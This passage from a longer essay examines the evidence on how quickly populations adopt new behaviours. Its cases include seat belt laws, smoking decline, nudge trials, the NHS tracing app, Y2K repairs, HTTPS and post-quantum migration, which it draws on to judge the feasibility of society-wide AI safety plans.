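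Edelmann and colleagues argued that the two camps disagreed mostly because they had asked whether adults change rather than how much. For 609 items from seven surveys, they divided the lasting variation in people's answers into differences between people that existed before the survey began and changes within people during it. Those changes accounted for a median of 9.4% of the variation, and at most 26% for any item. This shows that a few years of adult life usually change people's views little, but not that childhood fixes them, since the existing differences include everything respondents had learned as adults before their first interview.

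Gay rights was an exception. All six questions on it showed active updating in Kiley and Vaisey's data, which cover years when President Obama and other leading politicians were changing their own positions. Even so, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls took 19 years to rise from 27% (1996) to 60% (2015). Changes also lasted better when a person's circumstances supported them, such as friends made at a new church or a gun still owned two years after it was bought.

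Kiley and Vaisey's method cannot detect a shift that moves everybody's answers equally, so it could miss a society-wide change. Most of the survey questions also concern long-familiar subjects, whereas many adults may not yet have a settled view of AI. The evidence is strongest against plans that need people to revise old convictions about subjects such as government or religion within a few years.

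### A tipping point in the laboratory

If few people change durably in any one year, rapid change requires those few to get the others to change too. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority can do this. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random, showed them a photograph of a face and asked both to type a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own partners' answers, and every group soon agreed on a name.

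Then a minority planted by the researchers began typing a different name and kept using it. In five groups, the minority made up less than 25% of the group, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups, it made up between 25% and 31%, and Centola and colleagues found that at least 72% of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted player made the difference between failure and success.

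A simple model predicts about 80% of the players' choices. It assumes that each player types whichever name was most common among their last twelve or so partners. When a quarter of the group is planted, a player will by chance have met seven or more planted partners out of twelve about 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when a fifth is planted. Anyone who switches then shows the new name to others, which makes them more likely to switch too. Below the critical size, players who switch meet so many users of the old name that they switch back before they can get anyone else to switch.

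The naming game is an easy case for social change. Neither name is better, typing the new one takes no extra effort, and players lose money whenever they are out of step, so they have good reason to switch as soon as others seem to be switching. Nobody had grown up with the old name or built a career on it. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. In their simulations, the critical share rose to 40% when players remembered their last hundred partners, and fell below 10% when they liked the new convention twice as much as the old one.

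Many safety habits also lack the experiment's incentive, a reward for matching other players. Checking a suspicious phone call protects someone equally well whether or not their neighbours check theirs. Tipping is more plausible for practices that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents. Even then, a quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and the experiment's planted players never compromised.

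### Why sudden change is hard to predict

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a more general model of cascades in 1978. In it, each person has a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person joins in. These personal thresholds differ from a plan's adoption threshold, which describes when the plan starts to work. If x(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

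x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

and the process stops when it reaches a share at which F(x) = x.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One will riot alone, one will join when there is one rioter, one when there are two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window and everyone eventually joins. But if the second person needs two rioters before joining instead of one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. An observer who had interviewed both crowds beforehand would have found them practically identical.

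Granovetter found a similar result when thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25% instead of forming such a neat row. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 4% of people end up acting. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does, and no opinion poll could reliably measure a one-point difference in standard deviation.

Polls may miss even large differences for another reason, which the economist Timur Kuran described in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misstate their preferences in public to avoid punishment or ridicule, which he called preference falsification. Someone who privately hates a government may praise it until enough others have criticised it. Each new critic makes criticism safer for the next, so public support can collapse within weeks even though private opinion has hardly changed.

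Kuran's main case was Eastern Europe in 1989. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in late September to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. When pollsters asked East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 5% said yes and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The participants had not known how many of their neighbours were ready to march.

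These models explain how a norm that has lasted for decades can disappear within months, but they give planners little to rely on. Historians write about crowds that rioted, while nearly identical crowds in which one person broke a window and no riot followed leave almost no record, so tipping looks more common than it is. A cascade can also work against a safety plan, for instance if workers abandon a tiresome security rule once they notice colleagues ignoring it.

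### Seat belts

Seat belt use is a well-measured preventive habit, and Americans were slow to adopt it. Manufacturers first fitted belts in the late 1950s, and federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, yet only about 11% of drivers wore one in 1979, according to the National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*, a history of the US road safety agency's efforts.

Ignorance was not the main obstacle to seat belt use. Marist Poll cites a 1985 study, paid for by carmakers, in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41% used them. The 41% is probably too high, and may be self-reported, because roadside observers had put belt use at 14% the year before.

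Governments and safety groups tried persuasion first and laws later, with very different results:

| Measure | Place and date | Belt use |
|---|---|---|
| Local publicity campaign | Oakland County, Michigan, late 1960s | 18% to 21% of drivers |
| Nearly $1 million of paid advertising | South-east Michigan, late 1970s | Up 4–5 points |
| National outreach and education | United States, 1981–84 | 11% to 14% |
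| Belt laws | Australia, from 1970 | Just over 20% to about 75% |
| Belt law | New York State, 1984–85 | 16% to 57%, then 46% |
| Belt law | Britain, January to February 1983 | 50% to 93% of drivers |
| Highly visible policing of an existing law | Elmira, New York, reported in 1987 | 49% to 77% |

The best result from publicity without a law in the National Academies history is 36%, reached in Sweden in 1974 after a three-year campaign that also offered incentives.

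The first American seat belt law for adults took effect in New York in December 1984. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and McCartt, 1987) combined roadside counts with telephone surveys of drivers. Belt use more than tripled by April 1985, then slipped to 46% by September. Over the same months, the share of drivers who thought the police were enforcing the law strictly fell from 27% to 23%. Before the law took effect, 40% had expected strict enforcement. The police never enforced the law very strictly. Courts convicted about three drivers in every thousand that year, and most fines were $25 or less.

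Britain's seat belt law came into force on 31 January 1983. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, gives estimates from 55 roadside sites that 50% of drivers wore belts in January, 93% in February and 95% in March. Few other mass habits have changed so fast, but the law had taken two decades. According to *35 years of car seat belts* (2018), by the consumer group Which?, the group began campaigning for the law in 1962, and Parliament rejected or dropped 11 earlier attempts.

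The United States made seat belt use compulsory state by state. Between 1984 and 1987, 31 states passed laws and national use rose from 14% to 42%. Much of the pressure came from carmakers, who would escape a requirement to install automatic restraints such as air bags if states with two-thirds of the population made belt use compulsory. Use reached 71% in 2000, and NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts it at 91.3%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the rise from 1984 to 2000, has an r of about 0.17. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 26 years, though changes in survey method make this figure approximate. Seat belts are cheap, take two seconds to fasten and protect the wearer, yet their use still spread more slowly than the security practice imagined earlier, which took ten years to go from 10% to 90%.

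### Smoking

Smoking declined even more slowly, taking some forty years to halve among American adults. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later 42% of adults smoked. In the government's annual health survey, that share fell to 33% by 1980, about a quarter by 1990, 19% by 2010 and under 12% by 2021.

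Publicity against smoking had an early effect. From 1967 to 1970, a federal rule made broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements give free airtime to messages against smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7%. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to air the opposing messages, so most of those disappeared too, and consumption rose slowly for the next three years.

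Taxes work more predictably. Economists commonly estimate that in rich countries a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4%, because some smokers quit and others smoke less. In 2002 New York City raised its cigarette tax from 8 cents to $1.50 a pack, on top of a state increase, and in 2003 it banned smoking in nearly all workplaces, including bars. City health officials found that the share of adults who smoked fell from 21.6% to 19.2% in one year. That is a very fast decline for smoking, but about nine in ten smokers were still smoking.

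The contrast with seat belts has several causes. Nicotine is addictive, so many smokers who wanted to stop could not. The tobacco industry spent heavily to keep its customers, whereas carmakers ended up lobbying for belt laws. And no government made smoking itself illegal for adults, so governments relied on taxes and on bans in particular places. Society-wide AI safety plans also vary on these points. Asking people to stop using a product they enjoy, such as an AI companion, looks more like asking them to quit smoking, while asking them to add one quick step to a routine looks more like asking them to wear a seat belt.

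### Campaigns and nudges

Seat belts were, if anything, easier than average to promote through publicity. In 2004 the communication researcher Leslie Snyder and colleagues combined the results of 48 American mass-media health campaigns. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means the campaign made no difference to behaviour and 1 means it determined behaviour completely. The average was 0.09, with 0.15 for seat belts and 0.05 for smoking. Campaigns that publicised the enforcement of a law did better than those that relied on persuasion alone.

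A campaign to change behaviour can be worth paying for even if it falls far short of mass adoption. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran three months of advertisements in which former smokers described their illnesses. Researchers estimated that the campaign led 1.6 million more smokers to try to quit and that about 100,000 of them would succeed for good. That saved many lives at low cost, but those 100,000 were less than 1% of the country's roughly 45 million smokers.

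A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves all the options open. Governments have set up "nudge units" to test such changes and apply them widely. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares all the trials run by two of the largest units in the United States, 126 randomised experiments with 23 million participants, with nudge trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

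About 70% of the gap between published and government results came from selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to print striking results, and significant effects found in small trials are often overestimates. Most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudge used. Someone who estimates the effect of a safety campaign from published experiments could therefore expect an effect about six times as large as governments obtained.

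The 1.4-point gain was an 8% increase, which implies that about 17.5% of people were already doing the desired thing. Raising that share to an adoption threshold of 50% would take 23 nudges of average strength, even if their effects added up perfectly. But if a plan protects each adopter separately, one nudge sent to a million people still gains 14,000 adopters, for little more than the cost of a letter to each person contacted.

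### Changing behaviour before opinion

The belt laws suggest that people's behaviour can change without their opinions changing first, though campaigners often assume otherwise. According to Autocar's (2013) account of its own coverage, as many as a third of British drivers objected to compulsory belts in January 1983. Within weeks, 93% of drivers were wearing them. In New York, support for the law rose only from 64% to 71%, while belt use rose from 16% to 57% and then fell to 46%. Rood and colleagues found no link between support and use. Use even fell during the months when support was growing, and it was highest among upstate drivers, who supported the law least.

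Ireland's ban on smoking in pubs and other indoor workplaces, which began in March 2004, shows that opinion can shift after a rule takes effect. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed Irish smokers before the ban and again about nine months after it started. The share who noticed people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98% to 5%, and support among those smokers for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%. People also changed their daily habits within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, long before anyone could have said that their underlying values had changed.

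A rule that goes too far ahead of public opinion may not survive. Some American cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Belt use in some of these models reached 60% or more, several times the national rate, but drivers hated the interlock, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1974. An earlier trial with rental cars, described in the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), had already shown signs of this resistance. Drivers used belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars and on 56% in cars with both a reminder and an interlock, but a third of those who had tried any of the devices tested said they would disconnect it in their own car.

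A law also changes who needs persuading. Supporters of a British seat belt law spent 21 years convincing a few hundred members of Parliament, and after that most of the country changed its behaviour in a month. For a safety plan, the time T should include the lobbying, which may take far longer than compliance.

Enforcement depends on whether anyone can see the behaviour. A police officer can spot an unfastened belt from the roadside, and a barman can smell a cigarette. An inspector can't tell whether an office worker paused to doubt a fraudulent voice message, but can check whether the company requires a second person to approve large payments, which protects against the same fraud.

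## When has mass adoption met a deadline?

A law can change millions of people's behaviour within weeks, as Britain's seat belt law did, but most society-wide changes have no such law behind them. Some have still had to meet a deadline, including four well-documented cases that involved computers: an app to trace COVID-19 infections, the repair of software that could not handle the year 2000, the encryption of web traffic, and the current replacement of codes that a quantum computer could break.

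| Change | Deadline | Adoption needed | Adoption reached | Who made it happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-tracing app, England and Wales | End of the first lockdown, mid-2020 | 56% of the population, to stop the epidemic | 28% by the end of 2020 | The health service, Apple and Google, but each user had to install it |
| Year-2000 repairs, US federal government | 1 January 2000 | Every critical system | 99.9% two weeks before | Congress, the White House and agency heads |
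| Encrypted web traffic | None, apart from dates set by browser makers | Nearly all page loads | 95–99% in Chrome by about 2020 | A nonprofit, hosting companies and browser makers |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | Unknown, but 2030 for US federal agencies | Every system that protects lasting secrets or checks identities | 73% of people's connections to one large network, for encryption only | Browser makers and network companies so far |

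### Contact-tracing apps

A contact-tracing app uses a phone's Bluetooth to record which other users' phones have been close by. If one user tests positive, the app tells the others to stay at home, ideally before they infect anyone. The British government hoped an app would help it end the first lockdown without causing a second wave.

Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App*, simulated such an app in a city of a million people. The app suppressed the epidemic if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the population, used it. Some of their assumptions were optimistic, for example that everyone who received a warning would stay at home and only 2% would give up each day, but they also assumed, pessimistically, that everyone under 70 would go back to mixing as they had before the pandemic.

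In public, the University of Oxford rounded the figure to "approximately 60%" and added that lower uptake would also help. Many news reports left out the second part, so many people came to believe that an app was useless below 60% uptake.

Deaths in the simulations fell in a roughly straight line as uptake rose, although there was some reason to expect a high adoption threshold. The app registers a meeting only if both people have it, so if a share p of the population uses it, and users are spread evenly, it can register at most p² of all meetings. That is 31% at 56% uptake but only 8% at 28%. However, the size of an epidemic also responds non-linearly to changes in transmission, and Hinch and colleagues found that the two effects worked in opposite directions.

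The app missed its deadline. An early version failed to detect most iPhones, because Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth in the background. Apple and Google had announced in April 2020 that they would build contact tracing into their operating systems. The official advice to switch to their system came on 15 June, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The finished app came out in England and Wales on 24 September, when the lockdown was long over and cases were rising again.

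It also fell far short of its target. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, counted about 16.5 million regular users by the end of 2020. That was 28% of the population, exactly half of what the simulations had required, and about half of the people with a suitable phone. They then estimated in two ways how many cases the app had prevented:

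- **From the warnings.** The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, and 6% of the people who received one went on to test positive. Assuming that quarantine prevented 61% of the infections these people would have caused, the app averted 284,000 cases.
- **From differences between places.** Wymant and colleagues compared neighbouring local authorities that had had similar case rates before the launch. Those where more people used the app had fewer cases afterwards, by a margin that implies 594,000 averted cases.

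England and Wales had about 1.9 million confirmed cases in that period, so the app prevented between 13% and 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. It also saved between 4,200 and 8,700 lives. Each additional percentage point of uptake cut cases by 0.8% under the first method and 2.3% under the second.

Both estimates have weaknesses. The first depends on how many people stayed at home, and British surveys put full compliance at anything from 11% to over 80%. The second could include cases prevented by caution rather than by the app, because careful people were probably more likely to install it. Areas with high uptake already had different case rates before the app existed. Wymant and colleagues removed that difference by comparing only areas with similar earlier rates, but they could not rule out other differences. They thought the true figure probably lay between the two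 estimates. A later study, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

The 56% was therefore the level of adoption needed to stop the epidemic with little help from other measures. Saving some lives did not require a minimum level, or at least not one above 28%. When a society-wide plan has a required level of adoption, it is worth checking which goal that level is needed for.

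The app's backers also had reason to expect more users than they got. Surveys before the launch of such apps had found strong public support, but *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* notes that uptake was then disappointing in many countries. By contrast, Singapore's government announced in October 2020 that people would soon need its tracing app or a small electronic token to enter many public places, and more than 70% of residents had one or the other by the end of the year. Some of them felt deceived the following January, when the government admitted that the police could use the data.

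### The year-2000 repairs

To save memory, many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000 they would read the year as 1900, and nobody knew how many payrolls, power stations and aircraft would be affected. No supplier could fix this for everyone, because large organisations had written much of their own software. Each organisation had to search its code for dates, repair what it found and test the result.

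The US federal government began preparing its computers for the year 2000 slowly. In May 1997 only 21% of its critical systems were ready, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). A year later the figure was 40%, and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), warned in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that many systems would be late unless progress improved dramatically. The government missed its own March 1999 target. But GAO (1999) reported that 93% of the systems were ready by mid-May, and by 14 December agencies had finished 6,167 of 6,175.

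A logistic curve fitted to the first two figures would have predicted that about 75% of systems would be ready by the deadline. But the speed r more than tripled in the following year, from 0.9 to 3.0. Adoption curves describe how people behave under a given amount of pressure, and here the pressure kept rising.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credits sustained attention from Congress and the White House with helping federal agencies meet the Y2K deadline. Congress held over 100 hearings in four years, and a House subcommittee gave each agency a grade. The White House set up a council in February 1998 to oversee the work, and the Office of Management and Budget collected regular progress reports. Agencies also got the money they needed, including $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and expected to spend $8.38 billion in all.

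Private companies had no such overseer. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concluded that there was too little time to regulate them from the top down, except in industries already tightly regulated, such as finance. Instead, existing law made it risky to do nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about the year 2000. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

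Fear of lawsuits gave companies a reason to repair their software, but it also discouraged them from disclosing problems that other companies needed to know about. Congress passed an act in October 1998 that limited companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith, and another in July 1999 to discourage frivolous lawsuits. Companies also faced pressure from their customers and suppliers. For example, banks assessed the telephone companies, and power companies assessed both the banks and the telephone companies.

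The change to the year 2000 caused few serious failures anywhere, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was necessary. American government and business had spent about $100 billion, but countries that started late and spent less also had few problems. The Senate committee offered several explanations. Late starters could use tools and experience that others had already developed, some set their computers' clocks back, and many had staff ready to run things by hand. The danger had also been smaller than people thought. In early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, and by the end of the year tests had lowered that estimate to 0.001%.

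The failures in unrepaired systems were mild. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded. The committee still judged the spending justified given what anyone could have known in 1998. The case is still useful evidence about speed, because the repairs took place whether or not all of them were needed.

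The effort to fix the Y2K bug is a poor guide to AI. Everyone had the same indisputable deadline, whereas AI forecasters' timelines differ by more than a decade. Organisations could also test whether they were ready by setting a clock forward, as the US Navy did with a whole battle group in 1999. And a company that neglected its payroll software would be the first to suffer, so it had more reason to act than a company whose negligence mostly harms others.

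### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Without it, someone on the same café wifi can read a page on its way to the visitor, or replace it with a malicious one. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a small file that proves to the browser that it has reached the real site.

The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994. For the next twenty years, site owners generally had to buy certificates and install them by hand, and many sites that did not handle payments or passwords never adopted it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. By about 2020 the figure was 95–99%. Taking the middle of each range, that is as fast as going from 10% to 90% in five or six years.

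One cause was Let's Encrypt, a service that has issued free certificates since September 2015. Software requests, installs and renews them, so site owners need not do anything. According to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), a history by the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, the service was issuing a million certificates a day by September 2018, helped considerably by Squarespace and Shopify. Both companies host websites for small businesses, and once they connected their systems to Let's Encrypt, their customers' sites got certificates without the customers needing to know what a certificate was.

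The other cause was pressure from browsers. Google announced in early 2018 that from July, Chrome would label every unencrypted page "Not secure". The warning probably affected site owners more than visitors, since owners did not want customers to see it. Free certificates and browser warnings arrived too close together for anyone to measure their effects separately, but they dealt with different obstacles. The certificates made encryption cheap, and the warnings gave owners a reason to want it.

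Firefox's worldwide figures are lower than Chrome's. ISRG reports that encrypted connections rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and then stopped rising. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives 39% as the starting point, perhaps because it counts from Let's Encrypt's launch rather than its announcement a year earlier. All these figures count visits, not sites, so one very popular site affects them more than a million obscure ones. They therefore overstate how many site owners have acted.

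The last few per cent of traffic has been slow to move to HTTPS. Much of it goes to private addresses, such as office networks and home routers, for which certificates are still complicated to get. Among public sites, Thompson and colleagues found that many of the organisations responsible could have switched without much difficulty but had never given it any attention. Because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load, they announced a stronger default for Chrome, which from October 2026 would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS for the first time.

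### Quantum-resistant cryptography

Most of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, and organisations have to replace the vulnerable codes before anyone builds one. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, already exist.

For secrets, the deadline is earlier than that. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data are exposed if

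x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration to new codes will take, and z is the time until someone can break the old ones.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years (x), its migration will take five (y), and a quantum computer is twelve years away (z). Records sent after year 2 will be exposed, because they must stay secret past year 12. The migration ends in year 5, so the hospital will send exposed records for three years (x + y − z). To avoid this, it would have to finish migrating by year 2 (z − x). If the records had to stay secret for more than twelve years, even those sent today would be exposed, and no migration would be fast enough.

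Codes also prove identity, for instance when a browser checks a website's certificate. Nobody can use a future computer to forge a certificate today, so x is usually close to zero here and the deadline is z itself. The two jobs therefore have different deadlines, and work on them has progressed at very different speeds.

Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for nearly 20% of all websites (Westerbaan, *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet*, 2026), switched it on for all its customers' sites in 2022. A connection uses it only if the browser also supports it. Chrome began supporting it by default on desktop computers in 2024, and Apple's devices followed in September 2025. In late October 2025, Cloudflare announced that most human traffic to its network was using the new encryption (*State of the post-quantum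 Internet in 2025*, 2025). The share passed 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and had reached 73% by December (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026).

Almost all of the people behind those connections simply updated their phones, without making a decision about cryptography. In Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti says that ordinary people don't need to do anything, because they don't design the systems.

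The 73% covers only the connection between a person's browser and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare has to fetch the page from the website's own server, it opens another connection, which may still use the old codes, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains. The share has also grown more slowly, rising about 15 percentage points in the five months to April and about 8 in the next eight months. Old devices that no longer get updates may account for part of the remaining 27%.

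Identity checks have barely begun to change, and even the connections in the 73% still rely on the old kind of certificate. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) reports that identity checks are harder to change because they involve outside suppliers, old systems and users' devices, whereas a company can often update encryption centrally. Westerbaan, who works on the migration at Cloudflare, expects it to take "on the order of years, not months", quoted in ADMIN's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026).

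Meanwhile, the deadlines have been getting closer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order this year moved the migration deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. In April, Cloudflare set a 2029 target for itself after new research lowered estimates of how powerful a quantum computer would have to be to break current encryption. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. An organisation that began the year planning for 2035 expected to have nine years to migrate and might now have four or fewer.

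The new codes may need replacing too. At the start of December, Anthropic published mathematical results that slightly weaken the case for two of the main post-quantum standards. The attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). Still, the US National Security Agency is now telling the operators of national security systems to make their codes easy to replace as well as strong. If the codes had to change again, a browser maker could send out another update, but a water company that had just spent three years replacing its equipment would have to start again.

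Governments are using their purchasing power to speed up the slower part. New American national security systems must use quantum-resistant codes from 1 January 2027, and federal contractors must comply by the end of 2030. Cloudflare welcomes this and cites IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, as an earlier technology that federal purchasing helped spread. That precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because engineers published the standard in the 1990s and only about half of Google's users connect with it today.

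### Replacing millions of decisions

In these cases, adoption took only months or a few years when a default, a mandate or a choke point made the decision for many people at once. A choke point is a small set of actors through whom a change can reach everyone else, such as the makers of the main browsers. The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals similarly relied on a small number of manufacturers. When each user or organisation had to act for itself, adoption was slower or more expensive. Use of the tracing app stalled at half the target, and fixing the year 2000 computer problem cost $100 billion.

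A choke point also changes the odds for a plan with a high adoption threshold. Suppose 10,000 organisations decide independently whether to install a protection, and each has a 40% chance of doing so in time. Almost exactly 40% of them will be protected, so a plan that needs 50% is practically certain to fail. If a single supplier decides for all of them, and also has a 40% chance of acting in time, the plan has a 40% chance of success. For a plan that protects each adopter separately, the expected benefit is the same either way, but the result is less predictable when the supplier decides.

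Public health has a well-known version of this idea. In *A Framework for Public Health Action* (2010), Thomas Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arranged health measures in a pyramid with five levels. The base is social conditions such as poverty and education. The next levels up are changes that make the healthy option the default, such as adding fluoride to water, then one-off protections such as vaccines, then continuing medical care, and finally advice and education. Measures near the base reach more people and require less effort from each person.

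By this scheme, automatic encryption in a browser resembles fluoride, and a campaign that teaches people to recognise fraudulent messages belongs at the top of the pyramid. Frieden accepted that measures near the top could in theory have a large effect if everyone followed them, but argued that they achieve less in practice because they depend on people changing their behaviour for the long term. However, the pyramid is a way of organising experience, not a measured ranking, and Frieden recommended working at every level. He also noted that measures near the base tend to be the most politically controversial.

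Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had worked on nudges themselves, compared two kinds of policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). "I-frame" policies try to help individuals make better choices within the existing system, while "s-frame" policies change the system, for example through taxes or regulation. Chater and Loewenstein concluded that i-frame policies usually have small effects. They also believed that these policies draw attention away from systemic reform, and that companies promote them for that reason. The oil company BP, for instance, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

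If they are right, an AI safety campaign aimed at individuals could do harm even where it helps the people it reaches. They had some experimental evidence from a 2019 paper by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, which found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. But the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Campaigners who are honest about the limits of individual action may therefore avoid the problem.

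Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped found the study of nudges, replied in *The Rhetoric of Reaction Redux* that governments can use nudges and mandates together, and that critics too readily assume one will crowd out the other. Other commentators objected that the two frames overlap. A default is a nudge for the person who receives it, but changing the default for a billion people changes the system. Systemic reforms can also take decades to pass, or never pass, and small individual gains are then better than nothing. The tracing app supports the case for small gains, since it saved thousands of lives while only half of the intended users had it.

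System-level change has its own risks. Choke points can speed up a plan, but they can also block it, as Apple's rules did when they stopped the British government's first app from working. They also spread mistakes as easily as improvements. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

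## How can the steps of a plan be tested in advance?

Hosting companies and browser makers encrypted most of the web within a few years, although the people campaigning for encryption could not order them to. Nearly every safety plan also has a step that somebody other than the planner has to take. Anyone deciding whether to fund a plan has to estimate beforehand the chances that those people will cooperate, that the rest of the plan will work, and that it will all happen in time.

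### What other people can be expected to do

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a real plan treats only the actions the planner can take alone as the planner's choice. It can rely on other people only if they will predictably play their part. He objects when people work out what "we" should do about AI, where "we" is a government, an industry or all of humanity, and then make a symbolic gesture of support that won't cause the group to carry out the plan. His rule would allow him to write a paper in the hope that specialists in complex systems will find the problem irresistible and develop the theory further, because he controls the writing and specialists tend to work on problems that interest them.

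Suppose a charity's plan is for companies to adopt more secure software. This is only a wish under Wentworth's rule. It becomes a plan if the charity will pay two engineers to build the secure version into a popular hosting service, and the service's managers have agreed to switch it on for every customer.

The rule may be too strict, because people sometimes do surprising things when asked. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) shares Wentworth's dislike of "we" but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She thinks AI safety researchers dismissed the idea of slowing AI down because they considered only what their own circle could do. She argues that if anyone in the world has a good strategy, anyone who can talk to that person probably has one too. She also found people easier to convince than her colleagues assumed. Uber drivers and other strangers readily discussed the danger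 with her, and the median machine learning researcher in surveys already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. This is good evidence that people can come to agree but weaker evidence that they will act, since Grace notes that many people who accept the argument have not changed what they do.

The campaign group ControlAI provides a better test, because it counted the signatures it won. In late 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and staffers to see the statement all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. The first ten or so were the hardest to get, and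 after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. lgonza and a co-author report in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, and that only about three full-time staff did this work.

Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. Their comparison with eight other British campaigns is still informative. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, about half ControlAI's yearly rate. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" collected 412 MPs' signatures and got a Climate Change Act within three and a half years, but it had a far larger staff and its issue was already familiar.

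ControlAI has not yet secured a law. Its supporters in the Commons proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, but by early May the House had not considered it. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI can now use its own records to predict fairly well how a backbencher will respond to a briefing, but it has no such record of how a government responds to 125 signatures.

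A plan can also fail after persuading almost everyone. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd feared that Germany would use published research on uranium to build a bomb. His recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* describe a letter to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the danger privately and hold back certain results. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a historical study by Grace, credits Szilárd with keeping many sensitive results out of print. After Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, the effort largely collapsed, and several world powers started nuclear weapons programmes.

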